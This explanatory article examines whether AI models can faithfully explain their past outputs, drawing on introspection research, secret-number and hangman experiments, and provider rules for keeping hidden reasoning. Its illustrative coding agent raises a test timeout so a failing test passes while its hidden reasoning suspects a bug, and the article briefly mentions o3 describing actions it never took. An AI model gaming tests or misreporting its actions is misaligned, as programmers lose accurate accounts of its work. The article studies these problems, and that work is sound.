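# Can an AI system reliably explain its own past reasoning? Asking the same session and asking a fresh instance

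## What it means to ask a model why it said something

A large language model is a program that produces text. In chatbots it produces replies, and in coding assistants it also produces commands that other software runs. Users often ask such a system to explain something it did earlier, and it usually gives a well-written answer immediately. How far that answer can be trusted depends on how the system produced it, which readers can't tell from the wording.

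Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project folder. The assistant lists the files, runs a search, and deletes a file called "settings_old". The programmer needed that file and asks why the assistant deleted it. The assistant replies that the file looked like an outdated copy of the main settings and that nothing else in the project used it.

That reply could be a report, in which case whatever marked the file as an outdated copy in the computation behind the delete command also shapes the explanation. The reply could also be an inference from the visible text. The conversation contains a file name ending in "old" and a search that found no other file using it, so any programmer who read the log would offer the same reason. Or it could be a guess. Programmers delete files for a handful of common reasons, and "it was an outdated copy" would be a likely answer even from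 someone who had never seen the log. The true cause may be something the reply leaves out, such as a standing instruction, given forty turns earlier, to keep the folder under ten files. A single reply can also combine report, inference and guess.

### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment: the instructions from the company that built the product, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the results of any tools. To produce the next token, the network turns each token in the context into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes each token's list, taking into account the tokens before it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and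 Geld, 2026) describes an activation as a vector (a list of numbers) that indicates the state of the computation at a given layer. One trip through the stack is called a pass. The network's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, stay the same across passes and conversations.

At the end of a pass the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i, and T for a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

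pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the next step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If the only two possible tokens are "delete" at 70% and "keep" at 30% when T is 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 84% and 16%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 60% and 40%. Because the draw is random, the same network with the same context might have kept the file in the example, and a complete answer to the programmer's question would have to mention this.

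The new token joins the end of the context and the next pass begins. An answer of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred passes. To avoid recomputing everything about the earlier text each time, the software stores some of the activations in a cache. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) states that runs with the same transcript have the same model state. The software can therefore discard the cache and rebuild it from the complete text, so the cache is not a private memory of what went on.

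Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is in the context while the model produces the answer, so it can influence the answer, but the answer may not actually depend on it. Products often hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, and providers differ in whether they keep it for the next turn. A retrospective explanation comes after the output, usually because someone asked for it.

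### Faithful, plausible, and right by luck

Unlike everyday speech, research on explanation distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Šekrst and Geld take this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, along with the view that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation can have either property without the other. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there, or give a convincing account of factors that played no part. For the deleted file, "it looked like an outdated copy" is highly plausible, but the true reason might be one a programmer doesn't expect, such as "it was the eleventh file in the listing."

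Knowing that an explanation is faithful doesn't tell us how the assistant arrived at it. Suppose the file's name really did cause the deletion, as the assistant said. The assistant may still have read the log and picked the likeliest reason, as a stranger would. Its explanation is then no evidence that it can provide information beyond what is in the log. This method will also fail when the true cause is unusual, which matters because people mostly ask why after something unusual has happened.

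*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) discusses two exchanges with Google's Gemini models that show the difference. In one, Comșa and Shanahan asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They attribute this account to mimicry of the many human self-reports in the training text. In the other exchange, they told the model that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether the current setting was high or low. At a low setting, it answered "relatively low" and cited the consistency of its recent responses.

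Comșa and Shanahan accept the temperature answer as a minimal case of introspection. Their definition requires only that a self-report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the state to the report. Here the link runs through the model's own visible output. Critics of that definition, whose position *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarizes, also require privileged access, which is the ability to know something about oneself that an equally capable outsider with the same text could not know. The critics' definition is more useful to a user deciding whom to ask, because anyone can read a few paragraphs of output and judge whether they look random. If a model does no more than that when it explains the deleted file, the programmer could learn as much by giving the log to another capable reader.

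### The ways of asking

The programmer has several options, and they differ in the text that the model has before it when it produces its answer.

| Way of asking | Text before the model |
|---|---|
| Continued session: the question is the next turn | The conversation so far, including the output in question, tool results and whatever reasoning the provider keeps between turns |
| Resumed session: the user reopens a saved conversation and asks there | The saved history, which may lack the reasoning or hold a summary in place of older turns |
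| Transcript reader: a new run of the model gets the old conversation as a document | Fresh instructions, the pasted conversation, and the question about it |
| Rerun: a new run gets the original task again | The original task and files, without the earlier output |

A fresh instance that gets the bare question and no transcript can only guess.

A fresh instance reading the transcript may be given exactly the same words as the continued session, but as a record of what some assistant did rather than as its own earlier turns. Only experiments can settle whether this difference in framing matters.

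A rerun gives evidence about causes without relying on anyone's account of them. The programmer restores the folder, perhaps removes the suspected instruction, sets the task again and checks whether the file survives. This has to be repeated because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. At the 70-to-30 odds above, the file would survive about 30% of reruns even if nothing had changed.

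### What people do when someone asks them why

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from psychological research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everybody said it had not.

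In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of which were meant to steer their later answers. For instance, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

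Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked why they did something pick a plausible cause, using theories they already hold about what causes what. Their best evidence is a comparison with outsiders. Subjects read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file estimated how such details would influence a person. The two sets of answers correlated at between .77 and .99, depending on the quality. For intelligence, where people generally know what should count, the subjects' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' estimates .98. For how much they liked her, the subjects' reports correlated −.31 with the true effects.

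So the subjects were sometimes right, but they were no more accurate than people who had not been there. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the case. The same standard can be applied to a language model.

Critics have disputed the human results ever since. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that subjects may often have been right that another cause mattered more. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that effects measured across groups cannot establish what any particular person had introspective access to. Šekrst and Geld, who report the objection, think it does not undermine the weaker point that coherence does not establish accuracy. A later reanalysis of the job-application study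 found evidence that its subjects did have some introspective access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics who rely on the stockings experiment confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with looking back afterwards. Asking a model about an earlier output is asking it to look back, so even if that defence of human introspection succeeds, it does little to support the model's explanation.

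A second experiment avoided the problem of group averages. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately. Counting every form of detection, including those reported in later interviews, the figure was no more than 26%. This effect is called choice blindness.

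Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the reasons participants gave for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some of these reasons must have been invented, because they cited features that only the wrong face had. Others, given in the same tone, could only be about the original choice, as when a participant said he had chosen a woman for her smile while holding the picture of a solemn one.

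Psychologists call such invented explanations confabulation. The word comes from the study of patients with certain brain lesions. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) explains that these patients give false reasons for their behaviour and believe them. The word therefore implies sincerity, and it is hard to know what would count as sincerity in a language model. When applied to a model, it can safely mean only that an explanation is fluent but disconnected from the actual cause.

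That much of the comparison holds up, since a confident, coherent reason is weak evidence of its own accuracy whether a person or a model gives it. Checking it takes an independent record of what happened. Šekrst and Geld also describe a useful distinction from Ericsson and Simon's work on verbal reports. People can report what they attended to during a task more reliably than they can explain why they reached a decision. For the coding assistant, the matching questions would be "did you search for uses of the file before deleting it?" and "why did you delete it?" Only the log can settle the first question outright.

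People missed most of the swapped faces, but that rate does not measure how often a model's explanation is wrong. Memory also works differently in models. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to get worse with delay, as they forgot what had been in front of them, but text in a model's context stays there word for word. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted the choice-blindness design to fifteen language models. The experimenters credited each model with the opposite preference while its real first answer remained in the conversation, a record that participants in the face study did not have.

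In a later choice-blindness study by Rebouillat and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld cite, people's reports drew on both internal evidence about the decision and the experimenters' feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Whether a model has comparable internal evidence is an open question, and a resemblance between its explanations and people's would not settle it. Models learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote, including rationalizations, so a model's account could contain humanlike errors without coming from a humanlike process.

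## What a later question can reach: the argument from how the models work

Because of how these networks compute, a fresh instance that gets exactly the same context can rebuild everything the continued session had stored. Asking the session that deleted the file therefore has little advantage over asking a fresh instance. The original session seems the obvious one to ask because a person who did something usually remembers more about it than a log contains.

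### Rebuilding the earlier computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that puts every token through the same long calculation. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes this calculation as a program with a memory. The memory has one block per layer, and each block has one cell per token. At each layer, the program writes data into the current token's cell in that layer's block, then reads that cell and the cells of all earlier tokens in the block. It never reads a later token's cell or rewrites an earlier one. The cache is the contents of these cells.

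The equivalence follows in four steps:

1. Both runs use the same weights.
2. What the network writes for the 500th token depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to 500, in their order. A question that arrives later can't alter it.
3. Sampling takes place outside the network. The random draw that produced "delete" instead of "keep" affects later passes only through the word "delete" in the context.
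4. Any run with the same weights and the same tokens in the same order therefore writes the same numbers into the cells.

The fresh instance can process the whole conversation at once, with all the tokens moving up through the network in parallel, one layer at a time. As nostalgebraist explains, this carries out the same computation as going through the text token by token, and training depends on this, because developers train a network on whole texts and then use it one token at a time.

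So if a fresh instance receives the programmer's whole conversation followed by "Why did you delete settings_old?", it is as likely to give any particular reply as the continued session would be. The continued session has no extra information, because the only traces of the earlier exchange are the text and the numbers computed from it. For this to hold, the old replies have to appear as the assistant's own turns, because chat software marks where each turn begins and whose it is, and these markers are also tokens.

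### Where the equivalence breaks down

Ordinary use often breaks the condition that the context be exactly the same. Suppose the assistant wrote two paragraphs of hidden reasoning before the delete command, and the provider drops them before the next turn, as some do. The continued session then no longer has them either. When the software rebuilds the cache, it computes the command's activations from the shortened text, as if the assistant had issued the command without reasoning. A programmer who had saved the reasoning could add it to a fresh instance's context, and that instance would then have more information about the command than the original session.

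The product's standing instructions usually come first in the context, so changing one line of them alters the activations for everything that follows. A provider may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, in which case the same conversation runs through different weights.

Small numerical differences arise even when nobody changes anything. Computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who say identical requests get different results mainly because the server's load, and therefore the batch size,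 varies. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that the researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, and got 80 different completions, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When they made the order of operations independent of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. The original session has no advantage over a fresh instance in this respect, because the same noise affects it whenever the software rebuilds its cache.

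People most often depart from the original context by pasting the transcript in as a document. This puts new instructions before the old text and changes the role markers, so the activations differ throughout.

### The secret number

A user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only DONE. The model replies DONE. Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose, and it answers 7. Had it chosen 7 at the start?

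Yakov Shkolnikov works through this game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Every game with this opening has the same text up to DONE, so the network is in the same state at that point. If one game ends in 7 and another in 3, the difference must have arisen after DONE. This is clearest when the software uses temperature zero until the final question and a higher temperature for the answer, because all the games are then identical until the last step.

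The following figures are invented. They show how often each number might come up if someone saved the conversation just after DONE and asked for the number 100 times, restarting from that point each time.

| Answer | No number in the context | Reasoning "I'll take 3" still in the context | Same reasoning, removed before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 0 | 39 |
| 3 | 17 | 99 | 19 |
| 8 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
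| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Any other number | 20 | 0 | 22 |

In the first column, the question produces a set of odds, perhaps 40% for 7 and 18% for 3, and each repetition is a new draw from them. When the reasoning is in the context, the model can simply read the number. Removing the reasoning leaves the same text as in the first case, so the odds are the same and the counts differ only by chance. The model had written down a 3 in that game, but with the reasoning removed it is about twice as likely to say 7 as 3.

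The activations at DONE may already lean towards 7 over the other nine numbers. But that lean is the same in every game, so it can't be a choice made in this one. Even 100 sevens out of 100 wouldn't prove that the model had made a choice, since a strong enough lean would give the same result.

Shkolnikov ran a version of the game on two models whose weights are public, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt told the models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options, and the experimental software filled in the reply DONE. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten. When the instructions included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. When sampling picked an option and the software added it to the conversation, later answers matched it in about 99% of cases.

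One objection is that a model might settle on the same number in every game but report it unreliably. In these comparisons, the models reported a number almost perfectly when the context contained one, so unreliable reporting is a less likely explanation for the spread. It is still possible, because a number written in the text is probably easier to retrieve than one present only in the activations.

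Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option, and they answered whether or not there had been a reason. When sampling had picked the option, the models still gave reasons for it once it was in the conversation. When the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the models repeated that reason.

The experiment also suggests another explanation for some earlier results. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model pick a secret from ten numbers or ten named things while a second model asked yes-or-no questions. At several points they copied the conversation and asked in the copy what the secret was. The answers drifted, and they interpreted this as a change in the model's internal belief. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift fell to essentially zero once the context contained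 an actual choice, so the earlier models may have had no settled belief to change.

### Twenty questions and hangman

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, made a similar argument about the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and answers accordingly, but Shanahan and colleagues say a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the previous ones without ever picking an object. The set of objects that fit gets smaller as the game goes on. They suggest testing this with a chatbot that lets the player regenerate its last reply. When the player gives up and the chatbot names an object, regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that also fits all the answers. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of this game for students.

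Shanahan and colleagues gave no counts. They noted in a footnote that the problem is easy to avoid, for instance by having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue. Models that write a chain of thought can now do this routinely. The argument applies to these models only when the software discards their reasoning between turns.

Later researchers did count. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. After a stock acknowledgement they asked, "Is the number you're thinking of i?", for each i from 1 to 10, with 200 separate trials per number. If a model always has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, the chances of a "yes" must add up to one:

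P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The chances for the ten numbers add up to 1 however the model picks. If it always thinks of 7, the chance is 1 for 7 and 0 for the rest. If it picks evenly at random, each number has a chance of 1/10. For eleven of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, so they answered "no" to almost everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess at a number from 1 to 10 is probably wrong.

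Three models came within 0.2 of the correct total, but that isn't good evidence of a hidden choice either. One of them, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 0.08 with twenty and 2.18 with three, which means it answered yes to more than two of the three on average. All 17 models are old by now, but a more capable model would also have had no number to look up, because the stock acknowledgement didn't contain one.

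A second test by Huang and colleagues is weaker evidence than it first appears. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, but it still did so in 145 of 200 when the experimenters named the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. Most of the contradictions must therefore have some cause other than a failure to choose an object.

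Hangman gives a cleaner test because the experimenters could keep or delete the model's reasoning. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, begin with a proof. Let H be the public conversation so far and x the player's next guess. A model without private notes draws its reply y from odds that depend on these two things alone:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", so the word could be "game" or "lake", and the player guesses "m". The correct answer is yes if the word is "game" and no if it is "lake". The model's odds of giving each answer are the same in both cases, because H and x are the same, so it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly in both.

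The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either word as the secret. A model that always chose "lake" after that opening would play a consistent game without private notes. The proof therefore applies only to choices that vary between games and leave no trace in the text.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 50 games for each model and method. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked about five words that fitted the board, including the one just revealed. A model passed if it answered yes to its own word and no to the other four, provided it hadn't given the word away earlier. They repeated the test with a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the range of pass rates across the four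 models.

| What the model kept between turns | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Public conversation plus one of four add-on memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten at each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The memory systems helped little in hangman because their designers built them to recall what was already in the conversation. Keeping the reasoning helped far more. In the medical exercise, though, the smaller Qwen model passed only 16% of the time even with all its reasoning kept, and Baldelli and colleagues found that it strongly tended to give the illness away. So keeping the reasoning makes a consistent answer possible, but the model still has to use it properly.

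### From secret numbers to reasons

These games leave open the possibility that a model can sometimes report why it did something. Nothing in the text determines the secret number, but in the case of the deleted file, the likely causes are all in the text, including the file's name, the search results and the instruction from forty turns earlier. The text also determines the activations through which those causes led to the word "delete", so the network produces them again whenever it processes the conversation.

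Nobody can recover whatever varied between runs and was not recorded in the text, such as the random draw itself. It makes sense to ask what in the context made "delete" likely, but there is no further reason why the draw produced it this time.

### Do models have any access to their own processing?

Some researchers hold that a model can't access even the recoverable causes of its output. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, considers a model asked to explain an earlier output. Producing the explanation, he writes, is "simply another execution of the language model". A true explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the output, and if the model can't access these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside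 the process they describe, and wants chatbots to tell users, "I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour."

Herrewijnen and colleagues adopted this argument in July 2026 as the first of their three reasons for doubting that models' explanations are faithful. They call genuine introspection unlikely, whereas Sarkar calls it impossible. Their second reason is that asking for an explanation can change the decision. This is a problem when the question and the request for an explanation arrive together, but a later request can't change a decision the assistant has already carried out, such as deleting a file.

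Sarkar is right that E comes from new passes through the network, but the "if" in the argument is weak. Each new pass reads the stored cells of the earlier tokens, and those cells contain activations from the computation of O. On the forum LessWrong, *latent introspection and other open source introspection* refers to a post by the pseudonymous writer Janus on how information flows through the cache, and treats the contrary view as a misconception. The claim of no access is therefore too strong for activations. It still holds for other items on Sarkar's list, since a model has no record of its training data to consult and can't read off its own weights.

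There are many routes by which earlier activations could influence a later token. To get from one token to another that is m places later and n layers higher, information can make its moves across and up in different orders, which gives

(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

possible routes. For ten places and ten layers that is 184,756. The number shows how much the design allows, and says nothing about how much of it a trained model uses.

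The design also limits later tokens, which can read an earlier result only at the layer where the network stored it, as nostalgebraist points out. Suppose that in an imaginary network of 60 layers, the file's position in the listing pushed the network towards deletion at layer 50. The passes that write the explanation can read this only from layer 50 onwards, which leaves about ten layers to turn it into words. The file's name, by contrast, is available from the first layer. The final scores for "delete" and "keep" aren't in the cache at all, because the network computes them after it last stores anything there. A later pass would have to reconstruct them from what came before.

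Experiments that alter activations indicate that models can sometimes use these routes. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed only the stored activations of an earlier turn, not its words, and found that a model could later detect the change under some prompts. This refutes the claim that models can't use these routes, so Sarkar's proposed disclaimer claims too much. But it doesn't show that a model draws on earlier activations when a programmer asks about a deleted file and the text already contains a good enough reason. A chatbot could accurately tell users that nobody has checked its explanation against the process that produced the output.

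A fresh instance with the same weights and context would also have any such access, because it has the same activations to read. A different model given the same text would produce different activations. If models have privileged access to their reasons, the programmer should therefore expect to see it when comparing the assistant's model with another equally capable one.

Reading more explanations won't show whether a model uses this access. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, considers an explanation that leaves out something known to have changed the answer. The model may not have used that cause when writing the explanation, or it may have used it without mentioning it, and the transcript looks the same either way. Finding the cause in the activations doesn't show which happened, since any word in the context leaves a trace there whether or not the explanation depends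 on it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside four small models for evidence that their explanations depended on a known cause, and left the question unresolved.

Even without looking inside the network, researchers who know the true cause can compare the model's answers with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.

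## What a resumed session keeps and what it loses

When a user asks about an earlier output, the provider's software assembles the context for the answer. It may omit the model's original reasoning, replace old turns with a summary, or send the conversation to a different model. A model can reconstruct only what the text in its context determines, so these rules affect whether it has access to its old reasoning or can only infer it. The rules differ between models, and both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI changed theirs in 2026.

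Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. The agent runs the test, which stops after 30 seconds, and opens two files. In its hidden reasoning it writes that the retry code probably has a bug, but that rewriting it could break other things, so it will raise the time limit to 90 seconds instead. It makes the edit, reruns the test and replies, "I raised the timeout, and the login test passes now." The programmer asks why it raised the limit. Anyone with the visible log would guess that the server was slow and the test needed more time. Only the hidden reasoning mentions the suspected bug. (Written reasoning can itself be unfaithful, but assume here that it gives the real reason.)

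### The original, the encrypted copy and the summary

Developers use these models through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to a model and get replies. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide, describes in its late November 2026 version how the model's reasoning arrives in "thinking blocks" before the answer. Each block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and sometimes a readable summary. The developer's software sends the block back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt the copy to give the model its original reasoning. No setting shows the user the original, and recent Claude models return the summary only if the developer asks for it.

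A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If the programmer quotes a phrase from the summary and asks what it meant, the phrase may be new to Claude. Anthropic claims that summaries preserve the key ideas, but they might omit a half-sentence about a suspected bug.

Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. Under the setting that shows summaries, these updates look the same as summaries of reasoning, so a programmer could mistake an update for the agent's private reasoning.

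OpenAI's API similarly returns "reasoning items" that developers can't read, with a summary on request. In an example from OpenAI's guide about the capital of France, the summary mentions that a hint of Paris's charm might be a nice addition, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." So a summary can preserve an idea that doesn't appear in the answer, which is the kind of idea the programmer with the login test is missing. The hidden reasoning can also make up most of what the model wrote. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, o4-mini used 148 tokens to respond to a request for a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning.

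A model may not repeat its earlier reasoning even when that reasoning is still in context. Anthropic warns that several models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Such a model could refuse "Print what you were thinking before the edit." It seems less likely to refuse "Why did you raise the limit?", which it could answer from the same text.

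### When the reasoning disappears

A turn runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's reply, including all the tool calls in between. During the turn, Anthropic requires developers to send the reasoning back along with each tool result, and OpenAI tells them to do the same, so that the agent can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found that this improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. So models apparently make some use of retained reasoning while they work, but this result doesn't show whether they use it when explaining themselves.

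What happens at the user's next message depends on the model.

| Model | Earlier reasoning at the next user message, by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Stays in context |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and earlier, Sonnet 4.5 and earlier, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Dropped |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | Stays in context |
| OpenAI reasoning models released before GPT-5.6 | Dropped |

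Older documentation contradicts this table. An Anthropic page on context windows, from when Opus 4.6 was new, describes the API as stripping all earlier thinking, with no exception for Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *Extended thinking* lists Opus 4.5 and every model numbered 4.6 or higher as keeping it, as does the November guide. The newer rule is the one to go by. OpenAI's change is more recent. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described the API as discarding reasoning between turns.

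OpenAI now lets developers choose whether to include only the current turn's reasoning or whatever reasoning is available from all turns. OpenAI's late-November guide gives no default for the GPT-6 models, although GPT-6.1 Sol supports both settings. Each response shows which setting was in effect.

A model may not receive the old reasoning that a developer sends back. Under OpenAI's current-turn setting, the old items can stay in the request while the service leaves them out of the model's context. With o3, the OpenAI model that testers found describing actions it had never taken, the API accepted reasoning from earlier turns but discarded it. Anthropic's API also does this for its older models. A developer's log can therefore show that reasoning was sent with the programmer's question even though the model answered without it.

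Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are different because whoever runs them can read and store the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* still tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer, but someone investigating an edit could keep a copy and put it back.

There may also be no reasoning to keep, because recent Claude models adjust how much they reason for each request and can skip reasoning on easy ones.

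### Editing an earlier turn

Until recently, a developer could change an early message in a conversation and still send back the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (version of 1 December 2026) describes a check that stops this. When a developer sends back a thinking block, the API compares the system prompt (the standing instructions), the list of tools and the earlier messages with those present when the model wrote the block. The check applies to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

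If something has changed, the API rejects the request with an error by default. The developer can have it drop the affected reasoning instead, in which case, according to Anthropic, it removes the first thinking block that fails the check and every thinking block after it. If the programmer's session is twenty turns long and the software corrects a typo in the third message, the model would answer the next question without its reasoning from turns 3 to 20.

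Many ordinary programs make edits like this. Some agents put the current time in the system prompt with every request, which invalidates all the thinking blocks in the conversation. Others add a reminder after each tool result and delete it on the next request. Adding new messages at the end doesn't invalidate the thinking blocks.

OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. Its API removes a reasoning item if someone has inserted or edited content before it. Deleting whole items doesn't by itself trigger the removal, whereas Anthropic treats deleting an earlier message as an edit.

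Both companies present these rules as protection against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs without permission. Anthropic explains that users could get round the encryption by altering earlier messages so that Claude would write out its hidden reasoning. This means a model with its old reasoning in context can reproduce it in visible text. Anthropic doesn't address whether an ordinary "why?" leads the model to use that reasoning.

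### Switching to another model or account

A session can move to another model because the user picks one from a menu or because the software switches automatically. Anthropic's example of an automatic switch is a fallback model that takes over after a safety filter refuses a request. The visible conversation carries over to the new model, but the previous model's reasoning may not.

With Claude, the reasoning generally survives a switch to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.1 can read Opus 5.5's thinking blocks, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can read theirs. OpenAI keeps reasoning only if the new model is in the same family and at least as capable. Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses the reasoning.

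If the agent raised the time limit while running on Fable 5.1 and the programmer then switched to Opus 5.5 to save money, Opus 5.5 would be explaining another model's edit from the visible log. It would see the edit as its own earlier turn and have no reasoning from that turn to correct the impression. The loss may be reversible. Anthropic tells developers to keep sending the reasoning blocks after a switch, since a model that can read them will still get them. If the software does this, switching back to Fable 5.1 and asking there should work.

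Changing accounts can have the same effect. With Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic gives privacy as one reason, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose whatever the hidden reasoning contains. If the programmer sends the session to a colleague at another company who asks the same model the same question, the API drops the blocks and the model answers from less text, with no error or other sign that anything is missing.

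### Compaction and cleared tool results

Long coding sessions eventually outgrow the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a solution in which Claude writes a summary on the server to replace the older turns. The developer can request the summary at a chosen moment or set a length that triggers it automatically. In the automatic version, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API drops everything before the summary and continues from there.

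In the login-test session, the summary might read: "Login test timed out. Raised limit from 30 to 90 seconds. Test passes." This leaves out the suspected bug and the test output. If someone asks why it raised the limit, the agent can base its answer only on those three sentences.

A better summary might add, "Possible bug in retry code, left alone." The model can presumably read its retained reasoning when it writes the summary, so it could include this. But the line would be a retrospective explanation, written during compaction. If it were wrong, every later answer would probably repeat it, because the text that could correct it would no longer be in the context. Developers can replace the standard summary instructions, so they could ask for the reason behind each edit, though asking wouldn't make the reasons faithful.

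When a developer requests compaction, the last few turns can stay word for word and, under certain conditions, keep their reasoning. With automatic compaction or a developer's own summarizer, models subject to Anthropic's check on edits lose the reasoning even from the turns that stay.

Another method removes tool results and leaves the conversation in place. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how the API clears the oldest results first and replaces each with a placeholder. One sample configuration starts clearing at 30,000 tokens and keeps the three latest tool uses. Anthropic reasons that the model no longer needs old results once it has processed them. That may be true for finishing a task, but someone asking about an old edit needs those results.

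The developer's software still has the full history in this case, because the clearing happens on Anthropic's servers. A fresh instance given the saved transcript could read the original test output, even though the continued session can't.

### Reopening a saved session

Coding agents save their sessions so that users can return to them. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents writes the prompts and every tool call, result and response to disk. The user can continue the latest session, resume a particular one, or fork it by starting a new session from a copy of its history. Forking is useful for questions about past behaviour because it leaves the original session unchanged, so the user can ask the same question in several copies and compare the answers.

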